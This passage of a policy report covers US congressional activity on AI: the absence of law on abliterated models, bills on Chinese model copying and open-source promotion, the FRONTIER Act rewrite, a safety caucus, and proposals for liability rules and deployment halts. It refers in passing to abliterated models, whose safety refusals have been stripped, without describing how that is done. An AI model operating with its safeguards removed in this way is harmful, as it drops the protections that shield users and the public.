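Congress does not appear to have passed any law on abliterated models since then. Much of its work on open models has concerned China. That same month Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models by collecting their answers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The two House committees opened their investigation on 29 April, and they sent their first letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported progress on a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

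Broader AI legislation has moved slowly. Enterprise DNA says that the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended conflicting state laws for three years in exchange for light federal rules, stalled in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, expand safety incident reporting, and require audits when AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. These provisions seem aimed at developers of new models, so they might not cover a host that alters existing ones.

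More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Democrats won large majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for rules on AI liability and for government power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Congress could write either measure to cover hosts such as Abliteration, but an order to halt deployment would not remove a model from a home computer.
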